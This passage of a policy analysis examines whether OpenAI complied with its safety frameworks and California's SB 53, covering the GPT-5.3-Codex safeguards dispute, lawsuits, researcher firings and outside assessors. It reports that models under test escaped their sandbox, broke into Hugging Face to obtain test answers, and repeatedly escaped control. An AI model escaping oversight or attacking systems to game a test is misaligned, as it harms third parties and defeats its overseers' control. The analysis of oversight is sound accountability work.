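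A single owner can also miss something or give in to pressure. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and argued that AI companies should copy the layers of backup at nuclear power plants, so that one human mistake can't lead to disaster. By that standard, OpenAI should have both specialists in each area and someone above them whose only job is catastrophic risk.

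OpenAI can spread preparedness work across teams and still have one person in charge. The arguments for spreading the work concern where to place specialists, and they aren't reasons to leave the top post empty. OpenAI seemed to accept this in December 2025, when it sought a head after nine months of sharing the work between teams. The coming annual assessment of the Frontier Governance Framework is an obvious time to fill the post again or remove it from the list.

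## Do outsiders think OpenAI has complied?

In 2026, outside critics twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules, first over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and then over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it complied with the rules for GPT-5.3-Codex. California is suing the company over the Hugging Face incident, and no court has ruled on either accusation.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called it the first launch that the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three of the hacking benchmarks that the company uses as warning signs. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency.

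The Preparedness Framework has a table of requirements for each threshold. For a model at High in cybersecurity, one entry reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", and it applies to "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against the model itself, for instance if it deceives its developers or sabotages their work. In the neighbouring column, on risks, OpenAI wrote that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

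The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and that this model did not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card.

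OpenAI judged the model's autonomy using "proxy evaluations" and the opinions of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, especially since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim of ambiguity, writing after he read the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

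The text mostly supports Calvin. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the description of a risk, but the requirement beside it has no such condition. OpenAI wrote conditions into the requirements when it wanted them. For example, it required safeguards against misuse only for "external deployment", and safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment.

OpenAI's best argument is that the misalignment safeguards seem meant for a model that escapes control, a danger OpenAI describes as arising only in combination with long-range autonomy. A separate table, on the framework's research categories, also lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy. But that entry's stated condition is High or Critical capability in any tracked category, which GPT-5.3-Codex met in biology even without its cybersecurity rating.

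Another passage in the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. Low autonomy is therefore a claim for OpenAI to argue in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and the weaknesses in the evidence, rather than a reason to skip the safeguards. The claim is also hard to support, because the model must be incapable of carrying out tasks autonomously, and OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "proficiency in autonomous operations" in its system card. Long-range autonomy is narrower and means carrying out a whole severe attack without human direction, so a model could be good at autonomous tasks and still not have it.

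None of this proves a breach. The requirement covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, so whether the company complied depends largely on how heavily its own staff used the model. It doesn't cover public release, which was the main subject of the public argument.

### Can a system card clarify a framework?

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Removing a safeguard for every High model without long-range autonomy looks like a material change. OpenAI could have amended the framework when it released the model and published the new text by early March. Instead, it explained its reading in the system card and did not change the framework's wording.

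The system card is reasonable evidence of what OpenAI meant, but it is a poor substitute for amending the framework. If a developer could narrow a commitment in the same document that announces a release, the duty to follow its framework would mean very little. SB 53's good-faith exemption wouldn't solve this either, because it protects reasonable statements, such as the company's claim to have complied, but doesn't excuse a failure to comply.

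A bigger obstacle for the Attorney General would be that it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February. OpenAI didn't raise this point in its reported reply. It argued about the wording and said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers. A spokesperson for the Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

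### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. California's lawyers say the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents.

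The incident made OpenAI's February argument much harder to repeat. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, and agents that attack another company for days without human help seem to have long-range autonomy. "Where are the safeguards now", Johnston asked in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*. It would be a weak answer for OpenAI to say that running a model in a test isn't "large-scale internal deployment", because a model in testing can do the same damage if it gets out.

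Several experts thought the models had gone further and reached Critical, the level that triggers a halt to development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this incident didn't reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston also thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but that this could be disputed. One way to reach Critical is to develop exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough.

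The framework's second criterion for Critical capability fits the incident better. A model qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The agents evidently worked out much of the attack for themselves. OpenAI judges whether the strategy was new enough and the target hardened enough. A spokesperson didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after a review overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. A few weeks later, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra.

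### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The hack did not qualify because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly and there are no reports that anyone was hurt or killed.

The provision on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls may have been the closest fit, but it may not have applied either, because an agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone.

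OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

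OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack. But it might not cover an agent that took over someone else's computers to run its own work without touching confidential data, or one that knocked a service offline.

The request was a clear change of position for OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating the EU Code. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, suggested that the new rules could also help OpenAI stay ahead, because smaller competitors might struggle to pay for the extra security (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a rule isn't bad just because it benefits the company asking for it, and SB 53 already exempts smaller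 developers from its heaviest duties.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill that Wiener also wrote. He told Pho that the veto was a mistake. Newsom later signed the narrower SB 53. The bills Newsom signed in September 2026 deal with outside auditors, which is not the change OpenAI had asked for.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. Pennsylvania's attorney general also joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company, according to that office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

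California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that in the preceding weeks it had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards.

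Bonta says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is probably the most important new fact in the complaint, but the total could include minor escapes that harmed nobody, and Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. His objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, but it isn't a defence to the claim that OpenAI's own safeguards were inadequate.

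The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Those older laws suit the case better in some ways. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised in a framework, and it lets the state ask a court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 could still matter, because a business practice that breaks another law can also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

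Bonta named the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. He didn't name OpenAI OpCo LLC, which OpenAI made responsible for complying with SB 53, but he left open the possibility of adding defendants later. He already had some leverage over both defendants. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

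It is unclear whether the AI Office has taken any action over OpenAI since its enforcement powers began on 2 August. The office can ask a company for documents without telling the public, so an inquiry could be under way.

### Reviews of the documents

Other outsiders have judged what OpenAI's documents promise. The harshest assessment came from Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They sorted the framework's provisions by whether they require, encourage or allow an action, and compared the risks it covers with a large catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework calls for evaluating only a small minority of those risks and allows the CEO to deploy very dangerous systems.

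The paper is right about the CEO's power, but its title slightly overstates its case. The framework does contain firm requirements, including the duty to halt development at Critical. The Midas Project could make a specific allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex only because the text used the word "require". But OpenAI interprets those requirements and decides when they apply.

Stelling and colleagues (2025) took a more neutral approach in a study published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. For each safety measure in the EU Code, they looked for matching statements in companies' public documents, including OpenAI's. They found precedents for many of the measures, which suggests that little in the Code is wholly new to the industry. But they warned against treating a match as evidence of legal compliance. A company can describe a practice without following it, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex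 illustrates.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies. Its *AI Safety Index* for winter 2025 gave OpenAI a C+ overall. Only Anthropic scored higher, also with a C+. Such grades help compare companies, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a company broke a particular promise.

These 2025 reviews came out before the Frontier Governance Framework and assessed OpenAI on the April 2025 Preparedness Framework or its wider practices, so they are of little use in judging the document that California can now enforce most easily. That document would probably do worse on the test Coggins and colleagues used, because its commitments are vaguer and tie no specific safeguard to any of its tiers.

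### Who gets to see the evidence

Outsiders can read OpenAI's promises, but they need the company's help to check whether it kept them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

Just over a month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report.

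The next day, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

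The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while sharing something that METR needed to know, and OpenAI hasn't said what they shared. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators, as the researchers warned. SB 53 probably offers little protection here, because it covers certain safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General, and METR is a private organisation.

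The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These embedded assessors can publish their findings independently, which should make it harder for OpenAI to keep a serious problem quiet. But each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An assessor whose scope doesn't include internal testing, for example, might never see the records needed to tell whether OpenAI applied its misalignment safeguards.
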